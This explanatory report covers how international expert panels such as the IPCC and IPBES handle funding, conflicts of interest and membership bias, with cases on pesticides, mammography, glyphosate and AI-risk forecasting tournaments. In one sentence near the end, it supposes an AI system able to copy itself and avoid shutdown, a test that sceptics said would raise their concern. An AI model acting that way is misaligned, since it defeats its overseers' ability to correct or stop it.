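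Private foundations have given the IPCC's trust fund less than CHF 100,000 in total, including CHF 68,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation before 2010. Foundations can act quickly, as they did when American authors lost their travel funding, but they can switch to another cause just as quickly. They also tend to have views on the subjects they fund.

Norway asked the IPCC's secretariat to set out the pros and cons of taking more money from outside its member governments. IPBES already accepts money from companies, including the fashion groups Kering and H&M, and requires that private contributions not exceed public ones in any two-year budget period. Under that limit, companies could in theory still supply almost half of the budget. A lower limit on each donor's share would be a better safeguard, because a panel can survive losing a donor that pays 5 per cent of its budget much more easily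 than one that pays 30 per cent.

In the crisis of October 2026, the IPCC had cash it was not allowed to spend, so more money from any of these sources would not have ended the crisis. A rule that let the secretariat keep spending at the previous year's level until governments agreed on a new budget would have dealt with that problem. Governments would have to adopt such a rule by consensus, and those that gain most from the threat of a shutdown have little reason to agree.

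## How do panels guard against members' own interests?

A company can employ one of a panel's authors even if it gives nothing to the panel's trust fund. The IPCC and IPBES therefore have rules for individuals, which distinguish a conflict of interest from a bias.

Under the IPCC (2024) policy, a conflict of interest is a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. A bias is a strongly held point of view. The IPCC deals with bias by putting people with different views on the same team, but it expects someone with a conflict to resolve it or not take part. A scientist who has argued for nuclear power for thirty years has a bias, while one who owns shares in a reactor company has a potential conflict of interest. This is true even if the shares have never influenced the scientist's work, because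 applying the policy doesn't involve judging anyone's character.

A government post is not automatically a conflict of interest, but authors must declare official roles in a government agency that outsiders might see as one. When representing a government, they should also avoid approving any text they helped write. Government and commercial ties can overlap. Ukraine, for example, complained that a member of the UN's AI panel had a management role at a Russian state-owned bank.

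The IPCC policy has two tests for conflicts of interest. Authors must disclose any potential conflict, meaning anything that could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity. The policy describes an actual conflict more narrowly, as a case where someone could secure "a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions. Many people who work in industry would meet the first test but not obviously the second.

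### What the 2010 review found missing

In its 2010 review, the InterAcademy Council found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its chair, vice-chairs, co-chairs, authors or support unit staff. Only the secretariat had rules, because its staff worked for the WMO or UNEP. The Global Biodiversity Assessment and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment also had no conflict-of-interest policy for authors, and UNEP's ozone panels had at most a code of conduct, without disclosure forms.

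The gap had become embarrassing because critics were questioning Rajendra Pachauri's work advising energy companies and sitting on their boards while he chaired the IPCC. The council's reviewers did not investigate the claims. Pachauri said that he had given away all the money. That would remove the personal gain, but a board member still has a duty to the company. The council listed such duties among the interests a policy might cover.

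The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 and added procedures, a disclosure form and a committee that November (IPCC, 2016). The task group that drafted the policy looked at the rules international organisations use for salaried staff, but judged them inappropriate for volunteer scientists and a possible barrier to participation (IPCC, 2018).

The council proposed judging how far authors would be reviewing their own work and looking for fixed positions in their speeches and publications, but the current IPCC policy requires neither check. The council also wanted a senior individual, such as a new executive director, to review the forms. The IPCC gave that job to its elected officers instead.

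### What authors declare, and who judges it

Before they start work, authors complete the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024). They must give details of:

- pay from any company or other organisation with an interest in the subject
- research grants, speaking fees and free travel from such organisations
- shares and business interests, apart from broadly diversified funds they do not control
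- patents that the IPCC's work might affect
- expert testimony for a company or other organisation
- seats on the boards of companies, non-profit bodies or campaign groups
- who pays for their IPCC travel.

Only current interests count. These include a pending application for a new job, but not normally a job that ended last year. Authors must report changes every year.

IPBES's *Conflict of interest policy and implementation procedures* uses much the same definitions but arranges the judging differently.

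| | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges authors | The bureau of the working group that selects them | A nine-member Committee on Conflicts of Interest |
| Who judges candidates for the leadership | The elected members of the IPCC's executive committee, with two legal experts from UNEP and the WMO | The same nine-member committee |
| Where an author can appeal | The IPCC's conflict-of-interest committee | The IPBES bureau |
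| What happens if a conflict cannot be resolved | The person is barred, except for an author who makes a "unique contribution" and whose conflict the IPCC can manage | The person is barred |

A person can often resolve a conflict of interest by selling the shares involved or staying out of the relevant discussions. Anyone who refuses to comply with the rules cannot take part at all. Losing the position, which is unpaid, is the harshest sanction in either panel.

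At the IPCC, the people who judge conflicts of interest are close to those they judge. A working group's bureau chooses authors and then decides whether they have conflicts, so a finding against an author would also undo the bureau's own choice. Officers must step aside from their own cases, but they still assess colleagues. The IPCC once had an Expert Advisory Group on conflicts of interest, but an IPCC paper (2016) proposed deleting it, and the current policy has no such group. IPBES has a little more distance, because five of the nine members of its conflict-of-interest committee, one for each UN region, are chosen from nominees sought from member countries. However, the bureau chooses those five, and the other four are three bureau members and a legal expert.

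Neither panel's procedures include checking answers on the forms against other records. The IPCC tells authors that it relies on their "professionalism, common sense, and honesty". Both panels keep the forms confidential and destroy them after five years, which the IPCC counts from the end of the assessment cycle. The IPCC must publish a conflict only when it uses the exception for a unique contribution. The rules do not cover contributing authors or outside reviewers, so a company scientist can supply a paragraph or comment on a draft without filling in a form.

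### Bayer, Syngenta and the bees

IPBES faced this problem in its first thematic assessment, on bees and other pollinators. Pesticides were among the suspected causes of pollinator decline, and scientists disagreed sharply about neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides. IPBES's published list of experts includes Christian Maus of Bayer and Helen Thompson of Syngenta, two companies that make pesticides. CropLife International, the industry's trade association, nominated both, and both served as lead authors.

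Maus and Thompson were two of 63 chairs and authors, far below the 20 per cent limit on stakeholder nominees. That limit did not help, because it applies equally to trade associations and universities. Organisations, including some state research institutes, nominated 15 of the 63, or about 24 per cent, and hardly anyone objected to the ecologists among those nominees. The two scientists' chapters mattered more than their number. Maus worked on the introductory chapter, and Thompson on the chapter about the causes of decline, which covered insecticides.

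Many scientists considered the appointments a conflict of interest that endangered the credibility of the whole platform. In December 2014, *Publishing* (Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs, 2014), a letter to Nature, called for rules on who may write such reports. According to IISD (2014), the IPBES bureau had already agreed a temporary conflict-of-interest policy and was applying it to all experts. The secretariat argued that involving relevant experts in writing and peer review would guard against bias. Its head, Larigauderie, replied to the critics in Nature in January 2015 (*Pollinator assessment*, 2015). The plenary adopted the permanent policy the same month, and the two scientists kept their positions.

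Josef Settele, a German ecologist who helped lead the chapter on causes, defended the arrangement in an interview, NeFo's *Ein guter Bericht, der viele Akteure einbezieht*. He said the industry authors brought their own view, but discussion was limited to the studies the team was reviewing and nearly always ended in agreement. The team rejected some industry-friendly studies as scientifically unsound. He also thought companies would not accept a report if nobody had discussed their views. Other supporters hoped the two authors would help spread the findings inside the industry.

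Settele was defending his own chapter, and he conceded that readers could not tell who had contributed which views, because the whole team had edited the text. The chapter cited about 1,100 works, including his own research. He believed that authors in his position tend to give their own studies less prominence, but conflict-of-interest forms don't test that.

The strongest evidence for the critics came later, in an article by Gérard Arnold on the first draft of the pesticides section. *The first version of the IPBES report in question*, a notice from the French research laboratory EGCE, summarises the article. Arnold found that the draft's literature review was incomplete and in many places biased, and that it played down the risks of pesticides, especially neonicotinoids. Outside reviewers got much of this corrected. The published report acknowledges, for instance, that doses too small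 to kill bees can impair their ability to pollinate. Some other key points stayed as they were.

Arnold found that the draft was slanted, but the summary does not trace the slant to Thompson or any other author. A draft can be slanted because its authors missed papers or ran out of time. Still, this one slanted in the direction critics had feared, and peer review did more to correct it than disclosure, since everyone already knew where Thompson worked.

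Governments approved the final report's summary in February 2016. According to *Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES)*, a page from Germany's environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium), one of the report's core messages was that intensive farming, particularly pesticide use, poses major threats to pollinators. IPBES (2016) lists France, the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea among the countries that based national pollinator plans on the report. The two company scientists on the team did not keep pesticides out of the conclusions, but nobody can say whether a team without them would have used stronger words.

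### An oil-company employee at the IPCC

The IPCC now has a similar case in its author from Saudi Aramco, which is mostly state-owned. Tandon also counts five authors from the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center, a Saudi energy institute, the same number as from Oxford or the UK Met Office. A ban on company employees would exclude the Aramco author but not these five, although an institute in an oil-exporting state can also have reasons to favour some findings.

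The Aramco author must declare the job because the form covers employment. The bureau then has to decide whether the job creates a conflict that cannot be resolved. A reasonable person might well question whether an oil-company employee can be objective about cutting oil use. But an IPCC report does not set taxes or ban fuels, so it is hard to show that the author would gain directly from its conclusions. The bureau could defend either decision under the policy. If it handled a conflict by keeping the author out of certain discussions, the public would not be told.

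One author among 664 can have little effect on an IPCC assessment that hundreds of outsiders review. The risk depends on the author's task. An oil-company geologist may know more than most academics about whether carbon dioxide will stay underground, which is useful in a chapter on storage, but should not lead a section on how quickly the world can stop using oil. The IPCC could settle most doubts by publishing a one-line statement of each author's relevant interests and any limits on their role.

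### The new panel on chemicals

The problem is greater for chemicals, because manufacturers produce much of the safety data on their own products. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in June 2025. Its members are states, so companies and campaign groups can attend its meetings only as observers, without a vote. An Interdisciplinary Expert Committee oversees its scientific work, much as the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel does at IPBES.

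Keeping companies out of the plenary does not settle whether their employees can write assessments. The founding meeting left detailed operating rules, including a conflict-of-interest policy, to the panel's first plenary, held in Geneva in February 2026. In the pollinator dispute, IPBES had to defend two appointments while its permanent policy was still a draft, which suggests that the new panel should have such rules in force before it chooses its first authors.

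### Exclude them, or make them declare?

The people who know a hazard best often have a stake in it. Toxicologists work for chemical companies, weapons scientists for defence ministries, and some of the most persistent investigators of pollution for campaign groups. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) concluded in its policy that rigid standards would not work, because the most competent people in a field often hold several positions, some of which look like conflicts of interest but give them knowledge a panel needs. It also warned that allegations of conflict can undermine a report no matter how competent its authors are.

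Excluding people who have an interest in the outcome is simple to enforce, but it can leave a panel without the only people who understand a production process or a weapon. Exclusion can also be one-sided. If a rule bars company employees but not campaign staff, industry will see it as partisan, because a campaign group may raise more money if a report is alarming. Requiring members to disclose their interests keeps the expertise, but it depends on honest answers and on someone willing to act on them. Disclosure works worst for defence scientists, who may not be free to describe their work.

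A panel can set different rules for different roles. It can take evidence from a manufacturer's scientists, ask them to review drafts and publish their comments, but allow only people whose employers do not sell a product to write the findings about it. Under such a rule, Thompson could have corrected errors about Syngenta's products without being a lead author of the chapter on them. The panel would lose some of the daily argument that Settele valued. That loss seems acceptable when the panel is assessing the employer's product, but not when the connection is as loose as a past grant.

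There is little evidence that disclosure rules have changed how panel authors behave. Outsiders cannot compare what IPCC authors declared with what they wrote, because the disclosure forms are confidential and did not exist before 2011.

Laboratory experiments on disclosure give mixed results. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when they had to disclose how they were paid. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. Members of an author team are harder to mislead than these guessers because they can read the studies themselves. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict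 of interest refused more often when they had to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work better on conflicts that people can avoid, such as a consulting contract that a professor can turn down before applying to the IPCC. An employee of Bayer would have to change jobs to avoid a conflict.

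## Does a panel's membership change its conclusions?

Conflict-of-interest rules rest on the idea that an author's position can affect a report's findings. This is hard to test, because panels with different members usually differ in other ways too. They may answer different questions, admit different evidence or combine it by different methods, and some need governments to approve their summaries. A clean test would vary only the members. Nobody has run one on a standing international panel, but medical researchers have come close.

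In the 1990s RAND, an American research institute, asked panels of clinicians to rate when a treatment is appropriate, using the same literature review and rating scale. A panel of chiropractors only judged spinal manipulation appropriate for more kinds of back pain than a mixed panel did. In similar exercises, doctors who perform a procedure rated it more favourably than colleagues who do not. But some of the difference between any two panels is due to chance. When RAND researchers gave the same task to three panels with the same mix of specialties, the panels agreed only moderately about which operations were unnecessary.

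### Breast screening before the age of 50

Guidelines on mammograms, the X-ray scans used to detect breast cancer, provide a larger comparison. For women in their forties with no symptoms and an average risk, screening prevents some deaths but leads to false alarms and unnecessary treatment. Twelve guidelines on the question, with 178 physician authors, appeared between January 2005 and June 2011. Researchers compared the recommendations with the authors' specialties, disclosures and publications.

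| | Recommended routine screening | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors | 5 | 0 |
| Guidelines without one | 3 | 4 |
| Primary care doctors' share of authors | 38% | 90% |

Guidelines were also more likely to favour routine screening if the lead author had recently published a lot on diagnosing and treating breast disease.

Twelve guidelines are too few for a precise estimate. The odds of a recommendation for routine screening were about six times as high when a radiologist took part, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.57 to infinity, which includes the possibility that radiologists made the recommendation less likely. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A medical society that already favours screening has good reason to put radiologists on its panel, so the pattern could appear even if they did not change anyone's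 mind.

*Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening*, published in 2017, helps to distinguish the influence of a review's authors from that of its methods. It covers 50 reviews, some of which drew conclusions about more than one age group. Clinicians favoured screening in 12 of their 19 conclusions (63 per cent), and other authors in 13 of 40 (about a third). A review's design, such as how it selected studies, had no significant association with its conclusion.

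Much of the dispute seems to be about values. Allen and Pruthi, two doctors at the Mayo Clinic, point out that the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive care, and the American obstetricians' college interpreted the same mammography data differently. ACP Internist (2012), a publication of the American College of Physicians, describes a similar disagreement between that college and the American College of Radiology. The radiologists argued that the benefits outweigh the harms and that almost all women would accept the risks, while the physicians thought the benefits did not clearly outweigh the harms and wanted each woman to decide with her doctor. No trial can determine how many false alarms are worth one avoided death, so doctors who treat different patients may weigh them differently even if they all read the data correctly.

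In 2009 and 2016 the Task Force recommended routine breast screening only from the age of 50. It now recommends a mammogram every two years from 40, according to *National policies for screening and early detection of breast cancer*. The Task Force still consists mainly of specialists in primary care and prevention, so an influx of radiologists cannot explain the change. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the radiologists were simply promoting their own trade, though their college still goes further and recommends a scan every year.

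### Money and medical advice

Financial ties are common, and they are easier to count than habits of mind. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, found twelve studies, and most of the guidelines had some authors with ties to industry. The only evidence that these ties had changed the advice came from individual cases.

The share of guideline authors with financial conflicts of interest varies widely, even within one field. *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* found that the share ranged from none to 94 per cent across diabetes guidelines, with an average of 44 per cent. On average, 30 per cent of authors had a financial interest in a company whose patented drug their guideline recommended. Three guidelines disclosed no conflicts, so it seems possible to write a guideline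 without conflicted authors.

In 2020, Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled the available studies and published a better estimate of the effect in the BMJ, a medical journal. Guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device in question, but the confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.69 includes the possibility of no effect. For the radiologists in the mammography guidelines, they calculated a ratio of 2.1, with an even wider interval. A doctor's specialty may therefore matter at least as much as income, though disclosure forms focus on income.

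### Glyphosate

In 2015 two official bodies reached opposite conclusions about whether glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, causes cancer. The UN's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classed it as probably carcinogenic, and eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found that it probably was not. Two other bodies later agreed with EFSA.

| Body | Question | Conclusion |
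|---|---|---|
| IARC, March 2015 | Can it cause cancer at some level of exposure? | Probably |
| EFSA, November 2015 | Is the active ingredient hazardous, and is it safe as farmers use it? | Unlikely to be a cancer hazard |
| Joint UN meeting on pesticide residues, 2016 | Do residues in food put people at risk of cancer? | Unlikely |
| European Chemicals Agency, 2017 and 2022 | Does the active ingredient meet the legal definition of a carcinogen? | No |

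The usual explanation is that IARC identifies hazards, meaning anything that could cause cancer in some circumstances, while other bodies estimate the risk at the doses people receive. This fully reconciles IARC's conclusion with that of the meeting on residues, since a substance can be dangerous in large amounts and harmless in traces. It does little to reconcile IARC's conclusion with that of the European Chemicals Agency, which also classifies hazards regardless of the dose people receive.

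Rules on evidence explain more of that gap. IARC uses only research and government documents that are open to the public, so it left out many of the studies that manufacturers had submitted to regulators. It also looked at weedkillers as sold, which contain other chemicals, whereas the European classification covers glyphosate alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency agreed with the Europeans, and in 2019 Charles Benbrook compared its review of whether glyphosate damages genes with IARC's. The agency relied mostly on unpublished studies that manufacturers had commissioned, 99 per cent of which found no damage. IARC relied mostly on published studies, about 70 per cent of which found some. Benbrook has worked as a paid expert for people suing the manufacturer, but others can check his counts.

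IARC and EFSA also judged the evidence differently. IARC called the evidence linking glyphosate to a blood cancer in humans "limited", and EFSA called it "very limited". They disagreed more about the rodent studies. IARC gave weight to tumours that became more common as the dose rose, while EFSA considered these results inconsistent and within the range seen in untreated animals.

Membership may explain some of these judgements. IARC's 17 experts came mostly from universities and public research institutes, while the European regulators relied on agency staff and national officials who routinely work with company data. A specialist whom IARC had invited to its meeting later worked for law firms suing Monsanto, the original manufacturer, and the German institute that drafted the European assessment had copied passages from the manufacturers' application. But the two groups also differed in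 their rules and evidence, so nobody can isolate the effect of membership. Experts from all but one of the EU's member states accepted EFSA's conclusion, which suggests that shared rules and evidence can bring a varied group to the same answer.

### Economists and modellers at the IPCC

Nobody has matched IPCC authors' backgrounds to their conclusions the way medical researchers have for guidelines. The nearest study is by Esteve Corbera and colleagues, who in 2016 traced the careers and joint publications of the people who wrote the fifth assessment's report on mitigation. Many of them, including authors from developing countries, had trained at American and British institutions. A small number regularly wrote papers together, which the researchers took as a sign that a close-knit community influenced how the IPCC defines mitigation. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central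 to the work, and hardly anyone came from the humanities. Corbera and colleagues concluded that recruiting from more countries may widen the range of viewpoints less than people had assumed.

This evidence shows who shares a background, and any effect on the text is an inference, though a plausible one. A team of economists and energy modellers will probably have more to say about carbon prices and power stations than about how people live. The sixth assessment allows a partial check, because its mitigation report was the first to include a chapter on demand and the social side of cutting emissions. According to the chapter, changes in how people use energy, goods and services could cut emissions from the sectors concerned by 40 to 70 per cent by 2050. But governments had put the chapter in the outline before the bureau chose anyone to write it, so the new finding may be due as much to the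 mandate as to the choice of authors.

### Do climate scientists lean towards caution?

A panel can also lean one way because all its members share a professional habit, and replacing some of them with close colleagues would then change little. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and scepticism, and fear being called alarmist more than being called timid. As a result, they argued, climate scientists' assessments have more often understated changes in the climate than exaggerated them.

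Sea level is one of the main examples. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the authors did not think the research was sufficient to estimate it. The 2013 report, which included an estimate for ice flow, projected 26 to 82 centimetres for the end of the century.

The way the IPCC organised its authors seems to have contributed to the omission. In an earlier study, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people who had worked on the 2007 report. They found that the IPCC's previous consensus about the West Antarctic ice sheet had broken down partly because of new observations, but also because of how the IPCC had selected people and divided them into writing groups. The 2001 report covered sea level in a single chapter, whereas the 2007 report split the subject among several. This is some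 of the best evidence that the arrangement of authors affected an IPCC finding, though it rests on interviews about one case.

There are counterexamples to the general claim that scientists understate dangers. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing. Actual warming was slower, largely because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the scenario assumed. The 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A few cases can show that scientists sometimes understate a danger, but not how often. Where an IPCC summary is cautious, the governments that approved it may also be responsible.

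### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against what happens, as climate scientists can with their projections. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see how specialists and skilled generalists would answer the same questions. Just over half of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about events up to two years ahead. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

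The participants spent four months on the questions, first alone and then in teams, and could win money for persuading others. Because the long-range forecasts can't be scored until 2100, the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. The medians in the table come from Hadshar's summary of the AI results, and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it.

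| Probability by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. The figures for extinction caused by AI come from 29 AI specialists and 88 superforecasters. The two groups differed most on AI in percentage points. But the specialists' estimates were about seven times as high as the superforecasters' for extinction through nuclear war and about eight times as high for extinction through AI, so their greater pessimism was not limited to AI.

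Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views during the discussions. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of this, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

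The specialists may have given higher numbers because they knew more, or because people who fear a danger are more likely to study it. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which makes existential risk a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About 51 per cent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the specialists who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

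The estimates also depend on the format of the question. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, but the organisers did not run the same test on them.

### What later studies found

The Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the eleven "concerned" participants were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe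 caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not mainly due to misunderstanding. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly.

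The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the original tournament's shorter-range questions that now have answers, and finds specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four tests, while the specialists had given 24.6 per cent. But the specialists did worse on green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture.

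Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so it gives little reason to trust either group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which both kinds of forecaster also underestimated AI. It calls for more tournaments to find out which kind predicts AI better.

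More recent surveys suggest that events may be narrowing the gap between experts and superforecasters, which argument did not do. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly questions a larger panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In mid-2025 it asked them to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level eight. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered again in spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap.

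On some questions, the generalists are now more worried than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent. For a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The two groups may still disagree widely about extinction, since the sceptics of 2023 thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely even though they expected very capable AI this century.

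### How the mix of members changes the number

The tournament's medians show how much a panel's estimate could depend on its balance of specialists and generalists. Suppose a panel has to give one probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, every specialist on it says 3 per cent, every generalist says 0.38 per cent, and nobody changes their mind.

One way to combine such small probabilities is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

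- for the specialists, ln(0.03 ÷ 0.97) = −3.476
- for the generalists, ln(0.0038 ÷ 0.9962) = −5.569.

If specialists hold four-fifths of the seats, the average is 0.8 × (−3.476) + 0.2 × (−5.569) = −3.895, which converts back to a probability of about 2.0 per cent. The table compares this result with other mixes and with an ordinary average of the percentages.

| Share of specialists | Average log-odds | Probability | Ordinary average |
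|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths | −3.895 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Half | −4.523 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| One-fifth | −5.150 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Raising the share of specialists from one-fifth to four-fifths multiplies the log-odds estimate by about three and a half, even though no one has learned anything new about AI. The averaging method has a smaller effect, changing the estimate in each row of the table by at most about 60 per cent.

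The choice of specialists also matters. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent, while the concerned specialists of 2023 began at 25 per cent. The 2023 question was somewhat broader, since it included a permanent collapse of civilisation, but that probably explains only part of the difference. A rule that reserved seats for "AI experts" would let the selectors choose from either group.

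### Why thin data give members more influence

When evidence is plentiful, people with very different initial beliefs can reach similar conclusions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies a person's initial odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose one person gives a claim a 3 per cent chance of being true and another gives it 0.38 per cent. If both accept evidence that is 10,000 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, their estimates rise to 99.7 and 97.4 per cent. A panel of people who shared either starting view would report that the claim is almost certainly true.

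Temperature records, satellites and physics all support the finding that humans are warming the climate, which may be why replacing Robert Watson with Rajendra Pachauri as IPCC chair in 2002 did not visibly change it. The evidence about West Antarctic ice was much more limited in 2007, and the selection and grouping of authors seem to have affected the IPCC's conclusions about it.

There are no past cases of human extinction to count, so people must rely on analogies and theoretical arguments. The 2023 project showed that they disagree about how much weight such arguments deserve. In terms of Bayes' rule, they disagree about the strength of the evidence as well as the starting odds, so reading the same papers may not lead them to agree.

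Membership can also matter when data are plentiful. Mammography has had decades of trials, yet recommendations still varied with their authors' specialties. For women in their forties, the benefits and harms are close enough that a small difference in how panel members weigh them can change the advice. The conclusions of a panel that only estimates how many deaths screening prevents should therefore depend less on its membership than those of a panel that also recommends who should be screened.

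### What reporting disagreement can correct

A panel can show how its conclusions depend on its membership by publishing the range of its members' views. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the Institute's larger survey, disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. A report that gives only the median omits both. If the panel also gives separate results for each kind of expert, readers can give more weight to the group they trust more, as in the table above.

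An assessment is more useful if it gives the reasons for its members' estimates as well as the numbers. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what prominent optimists and pessimists about AI said on a popular podcast. It concludes that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, less about morals, and that outsiders can identify these differences without bringing the two sides together. An assessment could do the same by listing the points on which its members' estimates depend and the evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics of 2023, for example, said they would become more worried if an evaluator showed that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a dispute like the one over mammograms, the report would instead need to separate the expected numbers of deaths and false alarms from the judgement about which matters more.

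Publishing a panel's disagreements cannot add a view that no member holds. Seven of the twelve mammography guidelines had no radiologist among their authors, so even a complete record of those authors' opinions would not have included a radiologist's case for screening. Publishing disagreements also cannot show who is right. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and even those answers may not help much in deciding which group to believe about 2100.

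## Does government involvement make findings more likely to be accepted?

Supporters of intergovernmental panels argue that a government finds it hard to disown a text it has approved. Its delegates have questioned the authors, pressed their objections and agreed to the wording in front of other countries, which can hold the government to it in later negotiations. This argument was part of the case for making the IPCC intergovernmental in 1988. De Pryck, who has written a history of the IPCC, argues in the Green European Journal that a consensus among the panel's members is hard to challenge in the UN climate talks.

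A government can accept a finding by letting its wording through, by relying on it as common ground in negotiations or, in the strongest sense, by changing its policies because of it. Ownership might encourage the first two but do little for the third. Watson and Gitay (2004), in *Mobilization, diffusion and use of scientific expertise*, concluded that governments had developed and carried out too few policies based on assessment findings, except on the ozone layer.

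### The biodiversity assessment that governments ignored

The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 is the usual example given to warn against leaving governments out. Watson and Gitay call it an excellent academic document that had "almost no impact on policy formulation", which they blame on inadequate government ownership. A group of leading scientists had decided what to cover without asking companies, campaign groups or the biodiversity treaty's members what they needed to know, and then did too little to publicise the results. Robert Watson had co-chaired the assessment, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure. But he had also chaired the IPCC, which may have inclined him to see its methods as the solution.

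Drawing on archives and interviews, Hrabanski and Pesche (2015) report in *From the GBA to the IPBES* that scientists ran the project almost alone. Government representatives saw the text only occasionally, at the proofreading stage. About 300 experts took part, and ten of the thirteen chapters treated biodiversity purely as a matter of biology. The main funder was the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that governments pay into, but paying for the assessment evidently did not make governments feel that it was theirs.

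At IPBES, governments agree the scope of each assessment, nominate most of the experts and approve the summaries. They have received its work well. Several countries based pollinator plans on its first thematic report, and in 2022 the members of the biodiversity treaty cited its 2019 global assessment in their agreement on targets for 2030. A review that governments considered in 2019 found that IPBES had done much to advance knowledge but needed to strengthen its work on policy.

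The contrast is suggestive, but the two bodies differ in much more than the role of governments. The 1995 assessment cost $3.3 million in total, while IPBES planned to spend about $8 million a year in 2014 and 2015. IPBES is also permanent, and it serves a treaty that was barely in force when the earlier project began. The 2022 agreement is weak evidence that line-by-line approval in particular makes findings more likely to be accepted, because it also cites the *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, which the treaty's own secretariat prepares and governments do not approve line by line.

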